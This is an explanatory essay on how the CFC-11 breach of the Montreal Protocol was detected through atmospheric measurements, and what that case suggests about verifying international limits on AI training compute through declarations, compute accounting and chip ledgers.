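# Lessons of the CFC-11 violation for detecting covert breaches of AI agreements

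## The CFC-11 violation and what an AI agreement would limit

The CFC-11 violation was the secret production and use of a banned ozone-destroying gas, much of it in eastern China, after 2012. Officially reported production stayed close to zero throughout. Scientists who measure the gas in the air detected the problem, published the finding in 2018, and by 2019 were measuring a sharp fall in emissions. CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, describes the episode as the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

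The CFC-11 violation is an unusually well-documented covert breach, meaning a violation of an agreement that the violator hides while it or its government claims to comply. Anyone who proposes a treaty on advanced AI has to explain how the parties would detect such a breach. No published work appears to apply the CFC-11 case to AI in any depth, so its lessons for AI are inferences, and their value depends on how closely making a gas resembles running a computation.

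### The gas and the treaty

CFC-11 (trichlorofluoromethane) is a chlorofluorocarbon, a synthetic compound of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Companies used it in the chillers of large buildings and as a solvent, but mainly to make insulating foam for walls and refrigerators. It boils at about 24°C, so when foam makers mix it into liquid plastic, the heat of the setting plastic turns it into gas, which puffs the plastic up into foam. CFC-11 does not burn, and because the gas conducts heat poorly, the foam insulates better than foam filled with air.

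CFC-11 starts to do harm when it escapes into the air. It stays there for about 50 years, according to the Associated Press (2018), long enough to reach the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks it apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet radiation. CFC-11 still supplied a quarter of all the chlorine reaching the stratosphere when Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported the rise in emissions in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*.

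Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country now belongs to it, according to *Emissions of Ozone-Destroying CFC-11 Back on Decline (Pt. I)* by the American environmental group NRDC. The treaty phased out CFCs in steps, and by 2010 it had ended their production worldwide for any use that eventually releases the gas into the air.

The ban on production did not remove the CFC-11 already in walls and refrigerators. This stock, called the bank, was made legally before the ban and leaks from foams and equipment for decades. It totaled about 1,420 gigagrams in 2008 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). Emissions after 2010 were therefore not evidence of cheating in themselves. But without new production, the bank could only shrink, and emissions should have shrunk with it.

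### From the first rise to the decline

The world emitted a fairly steady 54 gigagrams of CFC-11 a year between 2002 and 2012. Montzka and colleagues, a team led from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), estimated that emissions averaged 67 gigagrams a year from 2014 to 2016, which is 13 ± 5 gigagrams, or about 25 percent, above the earlier average. They published the result in *Nature* in May 2018 and concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11 without reporting it. However, their simulations suggested that changes in atmospheric circulation might account for as much as half of the estimated rise.

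In mid-2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a non-profit that investigates environmental crime, and the *New York Times* reported that foam makers in China were still using CFC-11. Their fieldwork seemed to confirm illegal production and use, but three of the scientists who worked on the case point out in the University of Bristol's *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China* that it could not show how much of the global rise in emissions these caused.

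*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, May 2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise to eastern China. The region was emitting around 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mainly in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*. This increase more than doubled the region's emissions and accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Nobody has traced the rest to a particular place.

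In February 2021 *Nature* published two more papers, one on global emissions and one on emissions from eastern China. Both showed that emissions had fallen by 2019 to about their level before the rise. A NOAA fact sheet (2021) on the papers gives the following estimates, in gigagrams a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012, before the rise | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014 to 2017 or 2018, the elevated years | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
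| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The global figures differ a little from those of 2018 because the later calculation allows for year-to-year variation in the atmosphere. The error on the rise of 13 or 14 gigagrams is smaller than the error of 10 on each year's figure (NOAA gives 13 ± 7), presumably because a mistake about, say, how long CFC-11 survives in the air would push every year's estimate in the same direction and largely cancel out when one year is subtracted from another.

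These figures cover only the gas that escaped, and the factories almost certainly made a good deal more. If they used the gas to blow foam, most of it is still in the foam. On that assumption, NOAA estimates that illegal production added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the world's bank, equal to between about 6 percent and about half of the legal bank in 2008. Emissions are known fairly well, but production remains uncertain by a factor of eight.

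The motive is also uncertain. One possibility, mentioned in the Bristol account, is that some foam makers did not want to pay for the next generation of CFC substitutes after restrictions on the supply of the first generation, HCFCs, began in 2013.

### Compute as the thing to limit

The Montreal Protocol applies to a list of chemicals, and a laboratory can tell whether a sample contains one of them. An AI agreement has no such substance to test for. Governments worry about what a future system might be able to do, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) argues that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will acquire a dangerous ability. Proposals like this one therefore limit computation, an ingredient of AI development that outsiders have some hope of counting. The technical governance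 team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, wrote the 2025 proposal.

Developers make a large AI model by training it. The model makes predictions about an enormous quantity of data, and a program measures the errors and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce them. Thousands of chips may repeat this cycle for weeks or months. The whole process is called a training run, and its size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals.

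Scher and colleagues cite estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Both models were near the frontier in 2025 but not at it.

Quantities of chips also need a common unit, since a new chip may do the work of several old ones. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. A thousand chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 2,000 H100e.

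Some rough arithmetic connects the two units. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Suppose that it achieves half of this in practice. It then performs about 4.3 × 10^19 operations a day, and 1,000 such chips would need about three months for a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's. (With 8-bit numbers the same chips work about twice as fast, so an agreement would have to specify how it counts.)

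An agreement could set a threshold for training runs, a maximum size for clusters (groups of chips connected so that they can work on one job), or both. A threshold for runs limits how people use their chips, so an inspector who found a hall full of H100s would still have to learn what they had been computing. A maximum cluster size is simpler to check because it limits possession, which an inspector can verify by finding and counting chips. However, it also affects the many clusters that only run finished models for customers.

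### The reference agreement

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China in *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an August 2026 article in the magazine *War on the Rocks*. The agreement, referred to below as the reference agreement, has two rules. Each country must declare in advance any training run that will exceed a specified amount of computation on covered chips, and nobody may carry out a run above that threshold unless it has been declared and is being monitored. Daley does not give a figure for the threshold.

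Companies would do most of the work. National law would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive narrow reports on chip use and compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If it found a discrepancy, it could ask for managed access, meaning a visit under agreed restrictions. The two governments would decide beforehand what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

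The agreement forbids little. A country could train a model of any size if it gave notice and accepted monitoring, and each side would gain warning of the other's large runs. A covert breach would be an above-threshold run that its owner never declared. The comparison with CFC-11 needs care here, because after 2010 new CFC-11 production for foam was illegal even if reported, so evidence of such production was evidence of a breach. Under the reference agreement, whether a large training run is lawful depends on whether it was declared. One can infer from Daley's terms that an outsider who spotted a large run would also need the list of declarations to tell whether it was a breach.

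Daley acknowledges that the bargain makes sense only under certain conditions. Both governments must expect AI development to continue, doubt that a small lead would turn into a lasting monopoly, and fear the consequences of an emergency race to catch up more than they value secrecy. If a large lead could bring a permanent advantage, the country in front would have little reason to join. Daley assumes these conditions hold without arguing for them. He also defends including only two countries as a simplification, but a working version would need the cooperation of other states that host chips and cloud services.

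Limiting training compute also has weaknesses. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of operations, so a run below the threshold may eventually produce a model as capable as those the threshold was meant to catch. They can also improve a model's results without a new training run by using more compute when the model runs. Daley accepts both points but considers training compute sensible to monitor for now, because a very large run still requires chips, power and coordination on an industrial scale.

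### MIRI's stricter proposal

The MIRI team wants to halt, possibly for decades, the advance toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 16 H100s would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only two weeks to reach 10^22, so the limit on chips does much more to stop the large runs than the middling ones. The coalition would also track down existing chips, follow new ones from the factory, and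 restrict research into better training methods. The research restriction is the most contentious measure, and the team admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They propose it because the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three a year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a run of 10^22 FLOP could match what had once taken 10^24. Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could extend to disrupting a project by other means.

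### What exists in November 2026

No binding international limit on training compute appears to be in force. The MIRI team wrote in 2025 that the political will for the agreement it proposed did not exist, and governments have since agreed only to weaker arrangements.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that commits the companies to four layers of control: internal safeguards on their models, a team that checks the safeguards, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The commitment is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, although the text allows for turning it into law later. The accord does not provide for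 a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. None of the four layers limits or counts training compute. Since all the signatories are American, a binding version would still not cover developers in other countries.

The main public step since then came on October 4, when Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force". It is to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

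The dialogue between the United States and China has moved a little further. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on November 10 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He added that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

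The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account includes a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department in Washington had limited the use of some advanced chips and servers from a distance. The Chinese government objected to the new limits, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Washington is thus limiting China's access to compute unilaterally, and the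 two governments have announced no limit that would apply to both.

Of these arrangements, the incident channel comes closest to the reference agreement, since one government could in principle use it to tell the other about a large training run. But each government would choose what to report, and Bessent's description of the channel included no way for the other side to check.

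## Checking what governments declare

Like the Montreal Protocol, the reference agreement would begin with declarations, which are each party's own reports of the activity the agreement limits. Every member of the Protocol has reported its figures for every year from 1986 to 2023, according to *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), a data report by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that administers the treaty. Scientists could use this record to tell that the new CFC-11 production was unreported, but nothing in the record had indicated that the production was happening.

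### How a country reports

Article 7 of the treaty requires each government to send its figures to the Secretariat within nine months of the end of the year (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 7*), so the data for 2013 could arrive as late as September 2014. For each controlled substance, the government reports how much the country produced, imported, exported and destroyed. It also reports how much was used as feedstock, meaning that a chemical plant converted it entirely into another chemical. The treaty's limits exclude feedstock because a substance that no longer exists cannot harm the ozone layer.

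An official starts with a questionnaire. The current version, which the parties approved in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/12*, has six yes-or-no questions, one of them on whether the country produced any controlled substances that year. An official who ticks "no" ignores the production form altogether. After a "yes", the official fills in a table in which CFC-11 has a row of its own. All the figures are gross, and the Secretariat makes the deductions with two formulas:

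*Production = amount produced − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock*

*Consumption = production + imports − exports*

If a country makes 1,000 tonnes of a CFC, destroys 20 tonnes and uses 900 as feedstock, its production under the treaty is 80 tonnes. If it also imports 50 tonnes and exports 30, its consumption is 100 tonnes. The Secretariat then weights each substance by how much ozone it destroys, adds up the substances in the same group, and compares the total with the country's limit. For CFCs the limit has been zero since 2010, apart from a few exempted uses.

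Consumption in this sense is a poor guide to where a gas ends up. The treaty's definition of a controlled substance excludes anything already inside a manufactured product, so when a country exports insulating panels full of CFC-11, it does not report an export of CFC-11, and the importing country does not report an import.

### Why the zeros passed

The Secretariat can check whether a report has arrived, whether it has gaps, and whether its totals exceed a limit. A false report of zero CFC-11 passes all three checks.

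The Secretariat queries blanks in countries' reports but not zeros. In 2012 the parties agreed that countries should enter a zero in the form rather than leave a cell blank, and they repeated the request in 2017 and 2018. Eight countries left blanks in their reports for 2024. The Secretariat followed up with all eight, and each either confirmed that the blanks meant zero or sent new forms.

A total above the limit also leads to a query, but the same government answers it. The Ozone Secretariat lists eight cases from 2024 in which a country seemed to have exceeded its consumption limit and the matter was still open the following year. Five were resolved when the government corrected its figures. Mozambique, for example, had reported consumption of HFCs (a later generation of refrigerant gases) equivalent to 1,184,182 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The corrected figure was 652,110 tonnes, just under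 the limit of 655,255. There is no particular reason to suspect Mozambique, since these returns combine many gases and mixtures and small ministries make mistakes. But the formulas used to check the returns cannot show whether a correction is honest.

Other countries could have checked some of the figures. If one country reports an export and its customer reports no import, the two can notice the mismatch, and the Secretariat circulates summaries to help them. But countries do not have to name the source of an import. They named one for only 28 percent of imports by weight in 2013, though the share had reached 72 percent by 2024. The emissions from Shandong and Hebei suggest that some Chinese firms made CFC-11 and others used it. Even a perfect comparison would have missed that CFC-11, because no second country would have had a record of it.

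That left the Chinese government, which, unlike the Secretariat, had inspectors it could send into factories. The parties had also asked governments to report illegal trade, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXI/3* recalls, but a government can report only what it has found.

The declarations did not help establish the size of the gap either. After the 2018 finding, the parties agreed to "definitively quantify, locate and halt these emissions", according to IISD, a research institute that covers UN negotiations. They asked their Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a standing group of experts, for information on the possible sources. The panel modeled the CFC-11 emissions to expect from known production, use and leakage from the bank. It then compared them with the emissions scientists had inferred from air measurements, and estimated how much extra production would explain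 the difference.

According to the Ozone Secretariat's *CFC-11*, undisclosed production was between 10,000 and 40,000 tonnes a year from 2007 to 2012, and between 40,000 and 70,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018. In 2019 it was between 15,000 and 40,000 tonnes, some of which may have come from recent stocks. The total for 2007 to 2019 is 320,000 to 700,000 tonnes. Legal world production peaked at about 400,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s.

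Like NOAA's estimate of the growth in the bank, these figures depend on the assumption that the gas went mainly into foam. The 2019 conference abstract *Potential CFC-11 Sources and Their Potential Impact on Future Emissions and Banks* reports that modeling had eliminated most of the possible causes and that closed-cell foam, the insulating kind, remained a plausible one. This is decent support for the assumption, but not proof. TEAP's starting date of 2007 is also an inference. If it is right, undisclosed production had been going on for about eleven years when Montzka and colleagues published their finding.

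### Not knowing and lying

A government may falsely report zero because it does not know what its firms are doing or because it knows and lies, and the form looks the same in both cases.

For CFC-11, the evidence favors the first explanation. CFC-11 was a cheap industrial input, and the Ozone Secretariat lists commercial reasons for making it, namely its price and the difficulty of finding and using alternatives. It is hard to see what the Chinese state would have gained from secretly producing it for foam. Once the breach was public, China tightened its controls and enforcement, and by 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen by two-thirds from their elevated level.

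That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the government could stop most of the production once it tried, but a government that had tolerated the production all along might have done the same after the embarrassment of 2018. The scale also makes the innocent explanation harder to accept, because tens of thousands of tonnes a year is a lot for local officials to overlook. They may have known what the ministry in Beijing did not, or the ministry may have preferred not to ask. Air measurements cannot settle what anyone knew. Ignorance at the national level is still the likelier explanation, with moderate confidence, because no published evidence appears to show that the national government knew its figures were false. The confidence is only moderate because a government that was lying would have tried to hide such evidence.

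A government that did not know about a breach can use outside evidence to find the culprits, since it has police and a right of entry, but one that lied will dispute the evidence and may hide the activity better.

An undeclared training run above the threshold would more often mean that the government had lied, judging by the size of the operation. Such a run needs thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and a government that had signed an AI agreement would have strong reasons to know where its large clusters were. It might also want the resulting model for itself. Most of what the CFC-11 violation can teach about declarations therefore concerns the easier problem of a government that was probably willing to enforce the rule once it knew about the breach.

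Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a way to tell whether a government is complicit in a violation or unaware of it. Cloud providers and host governments would have to report violations on their computers or territory, because they should notice them before any international body does. Failure to report could then count as a sign of complicity. This rule would have counted China's silence about CFC-11 against it, and wrongly if, as is more likely, the government did not know about the violation. The inference would be safer for AI because there are far fewer large data centers than chemical workshops, but it would still be unsafe for a training run spread over many small sites.

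### Four claims to verify

Baker and his co-authors, most of them at the policy research institute RAND, set out what a verifier would have to establish before trusting a declaration about AI. They adapted their framework from that of the International Atomic Energy Agency and designed it for states determined to hide a breach. Owners and users of large clusters would declare which chips they have and what they do with them. The verifier would check two things about the declared uses and two about undeclared ones. The table's CFC-11 counterparts are an inference and do not come from the framework.

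| Subgoal | What the verifier must establish | Nearest counterpart for CFC-11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared computing took place as described | A registered plant made what it reported |
| 1B | Declared computing obeys the rules | The reported amount is within the limit |
| 2A | Declared clusters did no large undeclared work | A registered plant made nothing off the books |
| 2B | No large undeclared clusters exist | No secret plants exist |

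The Ozone Secretariat's arithmetic covers only subgoal 1B. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, since a rational violator will choose the one with the lowest risk of detection, which was an easy choice in the case of CFC-11.

A covert breach of the reference agreement would also fall under 2A or 2B, because it would be a large undeclared run. Compute accounting is the main technical answer to 2A, and a ledger of chips is the main answer to 2B.

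### How compute accounting would work

Compute accounting means checking that declared workloads add up to what a known set of chips could have computed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the goal in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation.

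A verifier could check a company's declaration of, for example, a data center with 50,000 H100e and a single 90-day training run.

1. Count the chips, and use cameras and repeat visits to make sure that none come or go unnoticed.
2. Measure the chip-hours, for example with electricity meters on the supply to each server. If every chip ran around the clock, the total is 108 million.
3. Check that the declared run really happened. The company provides the code, the data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier repeats some randomly chosen stretches and sees whether the results approximately match.
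4. Calculate how many operations the run took, and from that how many chip-hours it should have needed.
5. Subtract these chip-hours from the 108 million. A large remainder calls for an explanation.

Step 3 involves a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose doing it on a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides guard. The verifier would supply and secure the machines, while the company or its government would control what information leaves the building, ideally little more than a verdict.

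The difficulty is in step 4. The verifier would use a simple formula:

*Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)*

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the skill of the engineers, and values near 50 percent are common in training. A verifier cannot measure it directly and has to assume a figure. If the figure is too low, a skillful operator can finish the declared work early and have chips free for undeclared work. If it is too high, an honest operator with mediocre engineers will seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the best utilization that companies achieve in practice and helping honest operators reach it.

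The verifier could also use power sensors to estimate training compute, multiplying the energy the chips use by the number of operations a chip performs per unit of energy. But that number changes with temperature, clock speed, number format and memory traffic. Chips in training also commonly repeat calculations because this is faster than fetching the stored results. These repeats use power without adding to the model's training compute, so the agreement would have to cap them or estimate their share. A variant of this method checks whether the pattern of power draw over time fits the pattern that the declared job should produce.

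Network taps would record a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, so traffic that the declared job cannot explain would be suspicious. But to capture all the traffic, engineers would have to redesign proprietary parts that manufacturers sometimes package with the chips. The verifier would also need the key to read encrypted traffic.

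With on-chip records, AI chips would document their own work. Some chips already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run. If that software signed a record of every job with a secret key stored in the chip, the operator could prove which code and data had produced a model, and could not secretly omit a job. This would be the most precise method, but the chips belong to the inspected party, which has time to take them apart. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. Flaws in a chip's hardware usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

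### What exists and what is still research

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated the readiness of 20 such mechanisms. Those that an international agreement would need most were the least mature. The table combines these ratings with the open problems that Baker and colleagues list.

| Method | Available now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Counting and inspecting chips | Feasible with access to the site | Enough inspectors for continuous coverage |
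| Power sensors | Electricity meters for whole facilities | A reliable conversion from power to operations, and protection against tampering |
| Repeating parts of a run | Published test procedures | Defenses against faked records, and trusted clusters |
| Network taps | Designs on paper | Suitable devices, and a method for confirming a job from its traffic |
| On-chip records | Secure boot, operation counters, and a limited open-source version of signed records | Security against a state that owns the chips |

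Software can already recognize AI training from power use and network traffic. Ansari cites a classifier that was 95 percent accurate across ten types of model. But the operators in that test were not trying to fool it. An operator breaking an agreement would, and nobody has systematically tested how well such classifiers work against deliberate evasion.

Chips that count their own operations in a way a hostile owner cannot alter are further off. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years before enough are in use, which would mean some time between 2032 and 2034 if chip makers started now. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around both on-chip and off-chip methods until research makes substantial progress, and they see more immediate promise in whistleblower programs and other methods that rely on people. Scher and Thiergart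 are a little more optimistic about the near term, since inspectors with generous access can often substitute for missing technology. The problem is then political rather than technical, because the government that worries the other side most is probably not one that would let foreign inspectors watch its data centers around the clock.

None of these methods helps with chips that the verifier does not know about. For those, the parties would need a ledger that tracks chips from factory to scrapyard. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because few companies make advanced chips and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would first establish where the chips are, then track them with repeat visits, cameras or serial numbers that are hard to forge. Tracking new chips is mostly an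 organizational task. Ansari notes that fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced chips (those below 14 nanometers) in 2023, and rates a registry as possible in the near term. The millions of chips already sold would be harder to track, since the parties would have to reconstruct their history, including that of any smuggled chips.

### The European Union's self-declaration

The EU AI Act already requires a form of compute declaration. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer then has further duties, such as assessing and reducing the model's risks and reporting serious incidents.

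The developer calculates the figure itself, and Ansari finds that the European Union has no independent technical means of checking that the figure is accurate or that the developer has reported every relevant run. The Commission can request documents and evaluate a model, but only if it knows the model exists. The Ozone Secretariat is in a similar position, though the Commission can demand more from a company than the Secretariat can from a government.

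Most developers have good reason to report honestly under the EU rule, because it covers models placed on the European market. Customers will use such a model, competitors will study it, and outsiders can estimate its training compute. This scrutiny does not extend to a model that a state trains in secret and never sells. The EU rule shows that companies can routinely calculate and report training compute, but it is a poor test of whether declarations would be reliable if a government wanted to conceal its training.

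### A small difference between two large numbers

The EU threshold also gives a sense of how accurate compute accounting would have to be. Take the data center with 50,000 H100e again. Each performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and suppose that utilization is 40 percent. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the data center performs

*50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP.*

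A 10 percent error in the verifier's estimate for a single data center would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than the EU threshold, so an undeclared run of that size could go undetected. The estimate would have to be accurate to about 6 percent to detect a run of 10^25 FLOP, and to about 0.6 percent to detect one at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

Errors of 10 percent are easy to make. If the verifier assumes a utilization of 40 percent when the real figure is 45, the declared work needs only 96 million of the 108 million chip-hours. The other 12 million are enough for about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work, with no discrepancy in the accounts. Checking more data centers helps if the errors are random, because some will be too high and others too low, but not if the verifier makes the same mistaken assumption everywhere.

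The ledger of chips has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose, for simplicity, that the world has 10 million H100e. (The real figure is probably higher. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone.) A count accurate to 1 percent, which would be impressive, could still be off by 100,000 H100e. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, these could perform 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirty times the EU threshold. About 3,200 H100e, or 0.03 percent of the assumed total, could reach the threshold once in the same period.

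These figures are upper bounds on what an error could hide. Most of the chips missing from a count would be broken, in transit, counted under the wrong owner or scattered among small users. To break the agreement, someone would have to control thousands of them and run them on the same job. Still, a ledger alone probably cannot rule out a covert breach. Baker and colleagues accept that measurements from outside the chip are suitable only where a small fraction of undeclared computing would matter little. They expect this condition to become harder to meet as chips multiply and developers need less compute for the same result.

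CFC-11 was simpler in this respect because any factory making it for foam was in breach, however little it produced and however poor the national statistics were. Under a limit on training compute, a breach appears as a small difference between two large, lawful quantities: the computing the chips could have done and the computing their owners declared.

The ban on CFCs has some of this problem too, because it exempts feedstock. Six countries reported making 179,037 tonnes of CFCs in 2024, of which 178,988 tonnes was for their own feedstock. These figures combine five CFCs and do not show how much was CFC-11. Once the Secretariat adds exports for feedstock and the amounts that producers destroyed, the listed uses exceed production by about 3,600 tonnes, or 2 percent, presumably because firms also drew on stocks from earlier years. A verifier would again be comparing large lawful quantities,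 and an error of 2 percent would amount to thousands of tonnes.

MIRI's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities would avoid the subtraction, since an undeclared hall of 1,000 chips would itself be a breach. But inspectors would still have to find the hall.

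## Finding evidence the violator cannot withhold

The CFC-11 breach was discovered through an independent trace, an effect of an activity that others can measure without the violator's cooperation. China could report zero production, but it could not stop the gas from drifting to measuring stations in other countries. An AI agreement would be much easier to police if training a large model left a trace as good as this one.

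### Why the air kept a good record

The cheating was detectable partly because CFC-11 escapes when people use it. Makers of rigid foam lose between about 4 percent of the gas (in foam for appliances) and 25 percent (in spray foam) straight into the air, according to *Investigation of East Asian emissions of CFC-11 using atmospheric observations in Taiwan* by Adcock, Ashfold and colleagues. Makers of flexible foam lose all of it.

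CFC-11 has no natural source, so any of it in the air came from a factory. Winds spread it around the globe within a year or two, so a station on a mountain in Hawaii samples emissions from every country. Because the gas lasts about half a century, it accumulates in the air, and scientists can later estimate emissions for a year in which nobody suspected a violation.

Laboratories in several countries had been measuring the gas since the 1970s, and the Chinese government controlled none of the records that exposed the breach. Those records existed partly by luck, because scientists began measuring CFCs long before there was a ban to enforce. Matthew Rigby, the lead author of the 2019 study, told Eos, a magazine for earth scientists, that without them "we would have no idea that new production was occurring".

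The claim about natural sources will need a small amendment in the next century. The ocean absorbs some CFC-11 and will eventually release it, as Wang (2021) calculated in *On the effects of the ocean on atmospheric CFC-11*. By the middle of the 2100s, it should be releasing around 0.5 gigagrams a year, which a careless observer could mistake for illicit production.

### From concentration to emissions

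Scientists cannot measure the world's emissions directly. They measure the concentration of the gas and work backwards, which gives a top-down estimate. (A bottom-up estimate adds up emissions from reported production, use and leakage.) The simplest version treats the whole atmosphere as one box. Gas enters the box through emissions and leaves it when sunlight breaks the gas apart, so

*emissions = yearly change in burden + burden ÷ lifetime*

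where the burden is the total mass of the gas in the air. The change in burden is negative when the total is shrinking.

Adcock and colleagues give CFC-11 an average concentration of 231 to 234 parts per trillion (ppt) in 2018 and a lifetime of 52 years. One ppt of CFC-11 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 24 gigagrams, because the atmosphere contains about 1.77 × 10^20 moles of air and a mole of CFC-11 weighs 137 grams. At 232 ppt, the burden is about 5,570 gigagrams, of which 1/52, or 107 gigagrams, disappears each year. This agrees with the Associated Press figure of 2 percent a year.

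The table shows how the CFC-11 concentration should change at the two emission levels Montzka and colleagues estimated, one from before the rise and one from after.

| Emissions | Gas destroyed | Change in burden | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 Gg a year | 107 Gg | −53 Gg | −2.2 ppt a year |
| 67 Gg a year | 107 Gg | −40 Gg | −1.7 ppt a year |

An extra 13,000 tonnes a year thus slows the yearly decline by about half a part per trillion (ppt), or 0.2 percent of the concentration. The concentration kept falling during the breach, only more slowly, and one year's measurements would hardly have shown the difference. But the extra gas accumulates. After five years at the higher rate, the concentration would be about 2.6 ppt higher than without the breach.

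The upper atmosphere holds less CFC-11 than the air near the ground, so researchers use more detailed models than a single uniform box. These models shift each year's estimate by several percent but hardly affect the difference between years. An error in the assumed lifetime of CFC-11 has a similar effect. If the true lifetime were 57 years instead of 52, emissions would be about 9 gigagrams lower than estimated in every year. That is nearly as much as the whole rise, but the rise itself would hardly change. Allowing for the ocean reduces the unexpected rise by only about 0.4 gigagrams a year.

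Year-to-year changes in the rate of destruction are a more serious problem. If winds carried less CFC-11 up to the stratosphere for a few years and destruction slowed by 12 percent, the result at the ground would look exactly like 13 gigagrams of new emissions. Montzka and colleagues thought circulation might explain up to half of the rise, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 6 percent. This was a good reason for caution in 2018. Measurements taken close to a source avoid this problem because the gas reaches the instrument within days, long before the stratosphere affects it.

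### How the bank hid new production

Even a reliable estimate of emissions would not have proved a violation, because old foam and equipment were still leaking CFC-11 legally. Investigators had to show that these leaks could not account for the emissions.

Researchers used bank models, which track the CFC-11 held in products. Each year's bank equals the previous year's, plus new CFC-11 that goes into products, minus what leaks out or is destroyed. Leakage is the bank multiplied by a release rate, and detailed models use different rates for different products. A crude model with a single rate is enough to show the difficulty. If all 54 gigagrams emitted in 2008 leaked from the bank of 1,420 gigagrams, the release rate was 3.8 percent a year. With no new production, the bank would have shrunk to about 1,080 gigagrams by 2015, and leakage to about 41 gigagrams a year.

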